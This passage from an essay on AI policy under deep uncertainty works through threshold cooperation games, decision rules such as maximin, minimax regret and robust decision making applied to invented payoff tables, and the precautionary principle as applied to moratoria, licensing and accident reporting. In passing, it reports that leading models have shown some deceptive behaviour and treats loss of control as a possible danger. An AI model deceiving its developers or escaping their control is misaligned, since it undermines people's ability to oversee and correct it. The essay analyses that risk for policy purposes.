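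When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. It made no difference whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20. When the players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, none of 20 groups avoided it. These groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

The players' incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold, a player who holds back one needed chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That chip costs the buyer €1 and is worth €0.15 to them, or €0.20 with the ordinary return, although it is worth €2 to the whole group.

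Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, and compared five ranges, with ten groups in each:

| Threshold | Value to a player of one more €1 chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 |
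| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar game in which cooperation suffered most when players did not even know the probability of each threshold.

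These games explain inaction without justifying it. Each player would have gone home with €30 if all ten had bought every chip in the 100 to 200 game, and with €16 if nobody had bought any. The players knew that the disaster was avoidable and worth avoiding, and uncertainty mattered because it let each of them leave the cost to the others. AI companies could end up in the same position if there is a level of capability beyond which people lose control and nobody knows where it is. Each company might press on even though all of them would rather stop short. Unlike the game, a real race offers a prize for pressing on, but it also has governments that can enforce promises. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a treaty.

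### Restating the argument with the other baseline

One way to test an argument from ignorance is to switch which option counts as doing nothing and see whether the argument is still convincing. "Nobody knows what slowing AI would do, so let development continue" becomes "Nobody knows what continuing would do, so stop development". Both versions appeal to the same ignorance, so someone who accepts only the first must have some further reason, perhaps a belief that the benefits are large or that governments regulate badly, and should defend that reason instead. The same applies to supporters of a pause who accept only the second.

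Some arguments hold from either baseline. For example, if rivals will build the same system whatever we do, and our restraint would remove very little of the danger, we have a reason to go ahead. This argument depends on a claim about rivals, so we can look for evidence for that claim.

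## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are missing

Someone who doesn't know how probable a disaster is can still compare options systematically. Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed rules that require only a list of possible futures and a judgement of how well each option would turn out in each. Unlike Bewley's inertia rule, these rules don't require a baseline. Most of them favour action in the example below, but they can favour inaction with other inputs.

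Suppose a government can take no measures, prepare (with accident reports, audits, trained staff and emergency plans), or strictly limit what companies may build. It considers four possible futures. AI may be *modest* and change little. It may be *benign*, with large benefits and little harm. It may cause *preventable harm*, most of which preparation would avert. Or it may cause *stubborn harm*, which preparation would only about halve and strict limits would mostly avert. The invented numbers below show how good each result would be for society, where zero is the result if AI is modest and the government takes no measures.

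| Option | Modest AI | Benign AI | Preventable harm | Stubborn harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 100 | −200 | −200 |
| Preparation | −2 | 97 | −20 | −90 |
| Strict limits | −20 | 40 | −20 | −40 |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the standard procedure for such a choice. We first discard any option that is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. Nearly all researchers agree with this step, and it requires no probabilities. No option in this table is dominated, because each does better than each of the others in at least one future. We then have to choose among all of them, and Dominitz and Manski say that there is no single best way to do that, only reasonable ways.

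A decision-maker can first check how much the missing probabilities matter. Compared with no measures, preparation loses at most 3 points if AI does no harm and gains at least 110 if it does. Preparation therefore has the higher expected value whenever the combined probability of the two harmful futures is above 3/113, or about 2.7 per cent. A range from 5 to 50 per cent is enough to choose preparation over no measures, but it may not be enough to choose between preparation and strict limits. For example, if stubborn harm and benign AI are the only real possibilities, strict limits are better only when the probability of stubborn harm is above 53 per cent.

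### Best cases and worst cases

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the best possible result. Here that option is taking no measures, which could yield 100 points, compared with 97 for preparation and 40 for strict limits. Choosing it over preparation gives up a possible saving of 180 points for a possible gain of 3, and the rule would lead to the same choice if the harm were a thousand times larger.

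*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, is the opposite rule. We choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst results are −200 for no measures, −90 for preparation and −40 for strict limits, so we choose strict limits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of a threat to human existence.

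Maximin has well-known faults. It ignores what we give up in the good futures, so we would still choose strict limits if benign AI were worth 10,000 points with preparation and only 40 with limits. It also gives no guidance if one future is equally terrible whatever we do, because every option then has the same worst result. A fatalist who thinks AI may destroy us whatever we do therefore can't use maximin to argue for or against taking measures.

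The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between these two rules. We choose a number α between 0 and 1 to express our optimism, and score each option as

α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result).

In the example, taking no measures scores 300α − 200, preparation scores 187α − 90 and strict limits score 80α − 40. Strict limits win if α is below about 0.47, and preparation wins from there up to about 0.97. Taking no measures wins only above that, when the worst case gets less than 3 per cent of the weight. People who call the future unknowable can hardly justify so much optimism.

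Hurwicz's rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. If preparation failed badly against preventable harm, yielding −90 instead of −20, its score would not change. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of methods for deep uncertainty, similarly objects that only the most extreme probabilities affect the decision in versions of maximin and Hurwicz's rule that use a range of probabilities.

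### Regret and equal weights

*Minimax regret*, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, uses the results in all four futures. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between the best result any option could have achieved there and the result this option yields. We choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Modest AI | Benign AI | Preventable harm | Stubborn harm | Largest regret |
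|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 0 | 180 | 160 | 180 |
| Preparation | 2 | 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

This rule favours preparation. Strict limits do worse because they would lose 60 points if AI turned out to be benign. Critics of regulation have reason to find the rule fairer than maximin, because it treats lost benefits and harms alike.

We can also give all the futures equal weight and choose the option with the highest average. The averages are −75 for no measures, −3.75 for preparation and −10 for strict limits, so preparation is again the best option. As with the Frenchman and the glass of wine, the result can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list two kinds of stubborn harm instead of one, strict limits become the best option. But we would have to split benign AI into 97 separate futures to make no measures beat preparation.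 In this example, the case against doing nothing is therefore much less sensitive to how we divide the futures than the choice between preparation and strict limits.

### Inputs that favour inaction

A defender of inaction can object that the numbers in the table were chosen to make inaction look bad. Suppose that unprevented harm is 40 instead of 200, that no option scores better than −40 in the stubborn-harm future, and that preparation lowers the outcome by 30 points if AI is benign, perhaps because audits delay useful products.

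| Option | Modest AI | Benign AI | Preventable harm | Stubborn harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 100 | −40 | −40 | 20 |
| Preparation | −2 | 70 | −20 | −40 | 30 |
| Strict limits | −20 | 40 | −20 | −40 | 60 |

Taking no measures is now the best option under minimax regret. It is also best under equal weights, with an average of 5 against 2 for preparation and −10 for strict limits, and under Hurwicz's rule for any α above zero. Maximin produces a three-way tie. Preparation dominates strict limits, so we could have discarded strict limits at the start. With these inputs the case for inaction is good, and it hardly depends on which rule we use.

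Minimax regret favours inaction only if both changes are made. If the harm falls to 40 but preparation still loses only 3 points in the benign future, the largest regret is 3 for preparation and 20 for no measures. If preparation loses 30 points but the harm stays at 200, the largest regret is 50 for preparation and 180 for no measures. With both changes, the rule favours inaction because preparation would save at most 20 points and could lose 30. Anyone who relies on this result has to believe that the harm is limited and that measures are expensive. Both beliefs may be correct, but ignorance does not support either of them.

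### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than four futures and three options. Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method for handling such decisions by computer. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than starting with a forecast and looking for the plan that suits it best.

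The people with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model that connects them. The analysts test each plan by running the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, then search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common. Both groups then look for changes to the plan that would deal with those conditions, test the new version, and decide whether the improvement is worth the trouble. They may repeat the process several times.

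Lempert and colleagues used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a long-range plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, which differed in future climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. (This doesn't mean that it had a 60 per cent chance of failing, which would follow only if all the cases were equally likely.)

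The plan tended to fail, with costs rising steeply, when rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If any of these conditions was absent, the plan generally did reasonably well. The agency therefore considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and acting if it had. That change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The version the agency chose, which also expanded recycling and stored more surplus water for dry years, failed in 25 cases. Adding every available improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out.

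The people involved did not have to agree on how likely a drier climate was. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan.

We can improve the invented AI policy in the same way. Preparation does worst when harm is stubborn, so suppose the government adds a rule imposing strict limits if certain warning signs appear. The results might be −4 for modest AI, 92 for benign AI, −22 for preventable harm and −55 for stubborn harm. The largest regret is then 15, much lower than for any option in the original table. But this assumes the signs appear in time. If they appear too late, the result under stubborn harm might be −92, and the largest regret would be 52, slightly worse than for plain preparation.

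Analysts can also consider probabilities at the end of such an analysis. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. The researchers then worked out which probabilities would favour which policy. The combination was preferable if both severe climate damage and departures from the standard economic assumptions were at least moderately likely. A politician who can't estimate these probabilities precisely may still be able to tell whether they are above or below a threshold, as with the 2.7 per cent above.

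### Who chooses the futures and the payoffs

All these methods depend on the list of futures. As Dominitz and Manski point out, the decision-maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so these rules can't deal with unawareness. If nobody thinks of a danger, no option gets credit for preventing it. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument that a plan which does well across all the futures we can think of is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in those we can't, but they are not sure they would endorse it.

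A defender of inaction can use this dependence by adding to the original table a future in which any measure backfires because it drives AI development to careless companies abroad. Suppose that in this future taking no measures yields 50, while preparation and strict limits each yield −150. The largest regret is now 200 for each kind of measure and 180 for taking no measures, so minimax regret favours inaction.

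This is a serious objection to minimax regret, because one unlikely future can reverse the result. Weighting the futures equally would still favour preparation. But a supporter of measures could also add a future in which inaction is far worse than −200, so the defender of inaction has to argue that preparation could plausibly backfire on that scale. A government worried about backfiring could begin with a duty to report accidents, which is unlikely to drive many companies abroad.

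Leaving a possible future off the list can matter just as much. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government began guaranteeing insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to represent uncertainty about what future Congresses would do, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues let that payment vary from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. They found that the programme would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions; almost any payment other than zero would have reversed the official conclusion.

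The payoffs are also open to dispute, because they put lost lives, lost income and lost freedom on one scale, and people with different values will do this differently. In the original table, minimax regret favours preparation over strict limits only because preparation's maximum regret is 50 and that of strict limits is 60. If the results under stubborn harm were more than a fifth worse for every option, strict limits would win. They would also win easily for anyone who thinks human extinction is incomparably worse than a lost benefit and believes the limits would work. It is therefore better to try several sets of payoffs and see which conclusions hold across them than to defend one set.

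### Counting the futures in which a plan is good enough

Robust decision making does not specify how to make the final choice between plans. Its developers often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The choice then depends heavily on what we count as acceptable. If we accept any result above −50, strict limits pass in all four futures of the original table, preparation in three and no measures in two. If we accept any regret of 50 or less, preparation passes in all four, strict limits in three and no measures in two.

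Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robust satisficing implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that a plan does well in most futures, we have to count them, and counting gives each one the same weight. We might instead count probability assignments, meaning all the ways of dividing 100 per cent among the four futures. But if we treat all of these as equally likely to be correct, the average probability of each future is 25 per cent, which again weights the futures equally.

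Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. If the evidence is too thin to support any single assignment of probabilities, there may be no correct one. The whole range of assignments then describes what we ought to believe, and measuring part of that range is not the same as estimating how likely it is to contain the truth. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because the method's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The answer also doesn't help people who count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

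Looking for options that are good enough can avoid a problem that arises when looking for the best. An older rule, the *domain criterion*, chooses the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of probability assignments. In the original table, preparation is best under about 65.5 per cent of all possible assignments, strict limits under 34.4 per cent, and no measures under 0.1 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each assignment counts as one vote, and similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the government considers two slightly different versions of preparation, and each is best under half of the assignments that favoured the original. Each version then gets just under 33 per cent of the vote, so the rule chooses strict limits. Under robust satisficing, an assignment can count as a vote for every option that is good enough,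 so similar options need not take votes from each other.

This works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Robust decision making usually measures success by regret, which depends on what other options are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes halting AI development altogether, which would yield −30 for modest AI, −10 for benign AI, −30 for preventable harm and −20 for stubborn harm. The halt's largest regret is 110, so it is ruled out under minimax regret. But it does so well against stubborn harm that adding it to the list raises the largest regret of preparation from 50 to 70, while that of strict limits stays at 60. Adding the halt would therefore lead the government to switch from preparation to strict limits.

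Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that ended life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, in which case our regret would be zero. This is a good reason to check absolute results as well as regrets, but it doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

They also note that robust satisficing has no long-run record of success, because its users have applied it to decisions whose effects will take decades to appear. But they say we have little evidence about how any decision procedure performs over such periods, so the missing record hardly favours doing nothing. They reach no firm verdict on the rule. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* makes a more modest case for methods of this kind, defending them as rules of thumb that suit institutions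 facing many different problems. One of its examples is a project to strengthen London's flood defences for the next century. Building the walls too low would leave the city open to flooding and building them too high would waste billions of pounds, but climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead. The planners supplemented traditional analysis with ideas from the new methods, and they didn't need a complete theory of rational choice to do so.

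### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does a full calculation for climate policy, using 100 versions of a model as possible states of the world. It calculates the best emissions policy for each version and the regret of every policy in all 100, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, accounting for the uncertainty was a reason to cut emissions faster. Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of AI policy as of late 2026, though several groups have done parts of the work.

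Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, come closest in the amount of computing. They looked at three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation they had 31 possible actions, such as giving people more control over their news feeds, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the better candidates, looked for good packages. To test a package, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. A model trained to match the ratings of ordinary people then judged how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. Each package received the score

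αM − βC + γD,

where M is the reduction in harm, C the cost as the researchers judged it, and D the level of support among ordinary people. The weights α, β and γ express how much each of these matters (α here has nothing to do with optimism).

The results depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the algorithm chose only a few cheap and popular actions, but when reducing harm had the most weight, it chose many. Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm, and that policymakers should use the method only to decide what to study further. The method also differs from robust decision making. The two billion possibilities are packages of measures, and each package was scored against only three stories, all set about five years ahead. The search finds packages that score well for given weights, but it doesn't show how a package would do across many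 different futures.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to analyse the race to AGI, with explicit payoffs for the players. Unlike the invented table, it accounts for how rivals respond to what we do. But it studies what players would do given certain payoffs, and does not search for policies that hold up when the payoffs are uncertain.

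Others have used exercises with human players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants, including senior officials, had to respond to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Girven, one of the organisers, describes a larger series of 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. The stated aim was preparedness, not prediction. Such exercises can reveal gaps that no modeller had thought of, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act. But nine scenarios are too few to show the range of conditions under which a policy would fail.

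Several recent papers reason about robustness without computing it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and argues that countries which can withstand and recover from AI accidents may overtake those that develop advanced AI first. The argument is plausible, but all four futures assume large benefits from AI and differ only in the harm, so we can't tell whether spending on resilience would be worthwhile if AI's effects turned out to be modest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Sarma and colleagues say that plans for difficult scenarios are often useful in easier ones. In the invented table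 this is true of preparation, which has little downside when there is no danger, and much less true of strict limits.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explicitly recommends robust decision making for AI but runs no simulation. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in given emergencies. A public authority could then check their plans for gaps and conflicts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly concludes that governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress up to 2030, and recommends risk tiers, conditional controls and regular revision. Both papers use robust decision making, or the ideas behind it, to think about policy rather than to make calculations.

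The lack of calculation is understandable. The water agency could use a model of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how audits or licences would affect the chance of losing control of an AI system. A crude model might still be useful, because robust decision making uses models to find out which assumptions matter and does not need them to predict what will happen. Until someone builds one, claims that a measure would work acceptably in most AI futures, or that governments could safely leave AI alone, rest on their authors' judgement about a few hand-picked cases.

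## Deciding who bears the burden of proof and when precaution applies

Evidence about what AI measures would achieve is thin, so a lot depends on who bears the *burden of proof*. That side loses when the evidence is insufficient, as it often is under deep uncertainty. If supporters of a rule must show that it would help, and nobody can show this, the rule will not be adopted. If companies must instead show that their systems are safe, a lack of evidence will block the systems.

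### Why restrictions need public reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor make a political case for placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids something owes an explanation to the people it binds, and if it relied on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply the reasons. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race has no such duty, because readers can ignore the odds. The duty is heaviest when a policy requires large sacrifices that fall much more heavily on some people than others. They give the example of a limit on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", meaning that people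 who use high estimates of the danger to justify restrictions must defend those estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated.

This is a better argument than "nobody knows, so leave it alone", because it does not depend on the danger being small. Someone who privately puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent could accept it, just as a juror can suspect a defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit for lack of evidence. The argument also does not call for doing nothing, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject. They do not object to companies using extinction forecasts in their own decisions, and they think forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption.

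The argument applies mainly to coercion. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, contrasts requiring licences to develop certain models with spending more on defences against AI. Taxpayers have to fund those defences, but the spending doesn't force anyone to stop what they are doing.

It is less clear how controversial a belief must be before a government may not act on it. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI may end humanity, but they can also reject the belief that it won't, and a state that lets development continue exposes everyone to whatever danger there is. People who live next to a chemical plant can fairly ask why the government allowed it. A defender of the asymmetry can answer that the state acts against a company by restricting it but only fails to protect the neighbours by leaving the company alone,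 and many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Some advocates of precaution appeal to the same distinction, but the philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that passing a regulation is itself an action, so any harm it does falls under the stricter duty not to do harm, which supports the defender's answer.

That is a reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it leaves open how much more. Governments quarantine travellers in the first weeks of an epidemic, while doctors still disagree about how the disease spreads, and few people think this violates liberal principles.

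The case against extinction probabilities rules out only one kind of public justification. A legislator could still say that qualified people disagree about the danger, that today's systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend, and that reporting such incidents would cost little. Voters can check each of these claims without an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Measures that help whether the danger is small or large

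Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that fit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" is too strict if we take it literally. Fire insurance is not helpful on balance to someone whose house never burns down. In the previous section's first table, preparation lost 2 or 3 points if AI did no harm, so it would fail the requirement, even though it was worth doing if the chance of harm was above 2.7 per cent. The requirement is useful for finding measures that nearly everyone can accept, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a measure.

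Some precautions do meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a proposal for "dual purpose" policies, which bring other benefits even if they fail at their main task. For example, protecting hospital computers from AI-enabled attacks also protects them from ordinary criminals.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* wanted policies that would also help if the danger is high. This seems fair, and it would rule out complete inaction. It would also raise problems for some of their own proposals. They list measures, such as releasing models openly, that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can reverse a competition policy, but it cannot recall a model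 that thousands of people have already downloaded. The essay also says policymakers should prefer policies that are at least not harmful if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. That is close to the reader's requirement, and it counts against releasing the most capable models openly.

"A range of possible estimates" also needs limits. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, asks which range Narayanan and Kapoor mean and how much they think restricting AI would increase the danger. If the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, hardly any policy suits all of it. If it is narrower, someone has to justify excluding the rest, which takes the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters don't have.

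### The weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It provides that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

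The weak form of the precautionary principle contradicts the premise that what nobody can know gives no reason to act. It removes one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is among the principle's best-known critics, yet in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) he regards the weak form as a truism. People buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire, and he says no rational society demands unambiguous evidence of harm before it acts. So even someone who accepts all his objections to precaution may still have to reject the argument from unknowability.

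The weak form of the precautionary principle still allows one version of the argument for inaction. It covers only "cost-effective" measures, and we cannot call a measure cost-effective if we cannot tell whether it would reduce or increase the danger.

In 1998, scientists, lawyers, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, wrote a stronger form of the precautionary principle. Their statement calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. Sunstein remarks that everything then depends on what they have to prove. An AI company may be able to show that a model failed to design a weapon in a thousand attempts, but it can't show that the model will never contribute to a disaster.

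Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation. As he reads it, the principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year. The principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people digging wells with even more arsenic in them. Because that is also a possible health risk, the principle forbids the lower limit too. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal, and many substitutes for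 asbestos have their own dangers.

Applied to AI, the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both building advanced systems, because they might kill people, and not building them, because people might die of diseases the systems could have cured. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some dangers and ignore others. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains and fear new technologies more than familiar hazards.

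Steel considers several attempts to rescue the strong form and rejects most of them. One is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. This excludes far-fetched dangers, but if the activity and the precaution both pose dangers that meet the minimum, the principle still forbids both. Another is to apply the principle only to the danger at hand. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then not have to consider resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm.

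### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's example, in which you choose between two options knowing nothing about the probabilities. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B, as nearly everyone would.

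Gardiner adapted his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it is reasonable to use maximin when:

1. nobody can know the probabilities, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results; and
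4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have no sound basis, the first condition holds. Their argument then supports part of the case for precaution, which is a problem for anyone who treats missing probabilities as a reason to do nothing. Extinction is also clearly unacceptable.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate large benefits or even "miracles", which matter a great deal to a parent whose child has an incurable disease. One reply is that some outcomes, including extinction, are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. But maximin also requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum, and a halt in one country guarantees very little if others continue.

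People also disagree about whether losing control of AI is realistic. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a danger as credible if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. But someone who has no probabilities can't tell whether the chance is that high. The philosopher David Resnik's standard, which the encyclopedia also describes, avoids this problem because it instead requires scientific arguments that make the danger plausible, for instance through precedent, analogy or coherence with other knowledge. Loss of control has some support of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, although they regard this as an engineering problem.

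Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision. If a precaution has minor downsides and prevents a possible catastrophe, many other rules recommend it too, so the example doesn't show which rule to follow when the downsides are serious. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner has captured even the clear cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better. The invented example in the previous section supports Steel. Most of the rules there ranked preparation above no measures, but they differed on strict limits, the question on which governments need the most help.

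Sunstein accepts worst-case reasoning in some situations. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, and *Averting Catastrophe* accepts that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. In 2024, Sunstein wrote that worst-case reasoning still goes wrong when removing the worst case would impose high risks and costs, destroy large benefits, or create new dangers of unknown probability. Critics of AI regulation say that strict limits would do all three.

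### A moratorium, licences and reports under Steel's test

Steel answers the paralysis objection by arguing that the precautionary principle is incomplete until someone specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. One version is "If an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, ban it." Another is "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, use a feasible alternative." Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat, which involves two conditions. *Consistency* requires that the version used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least burdensome precaution that meets the consistency condition.

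It makes more sense to compare efficiency only among measures that protect about equally well, because otherwise the cheapest measure would always win, however little it achieved. The table applies two versions of the test to three AI measures. The first requires only that a catastrophe be possible, and the second requires a credible mechanism and some evidence for it.

| Measure | Consistent if any possibility counts? | Consistent if a credible mechanism is required? | Cheaper measure that might protect as well |
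|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on more capable models | No: a less careful rival might take the lead | Depends on its length and on who joins | Licensing, if regulators can recognise dangerous models |
| Licensing before release | No: a flaw in one approved model might spread everywhere | Probably | Audits, if companies act on the findings |
| Mandatory reporting of accidents | No: a leaked report might help an attacker | Yes | Voluntary reporting, if companies really do it |

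With the first version, even a duty to report accidents fails, which is Sunstein's objection again. The second version separates the measures.

A moratorium has the most serious side effects, including the benefits that people lose while they wait. Sunstein compares this loss to the "drug lag", in which strict testing protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each year of delay would then result in 600,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. If we define a catastrophe as a million deaths, a two-year moratorium would be catastrophic but a one-year moratorium would not.

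That result depends too much on where we draw the line, and it ignores how much worse extinction would be. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 600,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0075 percentage points. If AI would prevent 10 per cent of deaths, the figure rises to 0.075 points. Both figures are small compared with most published estimates of the danger, so lost cures alone are a weak argument against a short moratorium. A much stronger objection is that the moratorium might not lower the probability at all, or might raise it by letting countries that did not join take the lead.

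*Licensing* delays only the models that need approval, so less is lost. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. The worms are evidence of expensive damage but not of catastrophe, so licensing probably passes the consistency requirement. Whether it is efficient depends on what companies would do without it. Independent audits cost less and may be enough if companies respond to bad findings. If a company would release a dangerous model anyway, the regulator needs the power to block it and tests good enough to detect the danger.

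*Mandatory reporting* passes most easily, since officials can keep sensitive details confidential. But reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they can stop a small failure from recurring on a larger scale but can't protect against a first accident that nobody survives. Reporting is worth having whether or not the concern is a sudden and irreversible loss of control, but if it is, reporting is not a less burdensome substitute for licensing.

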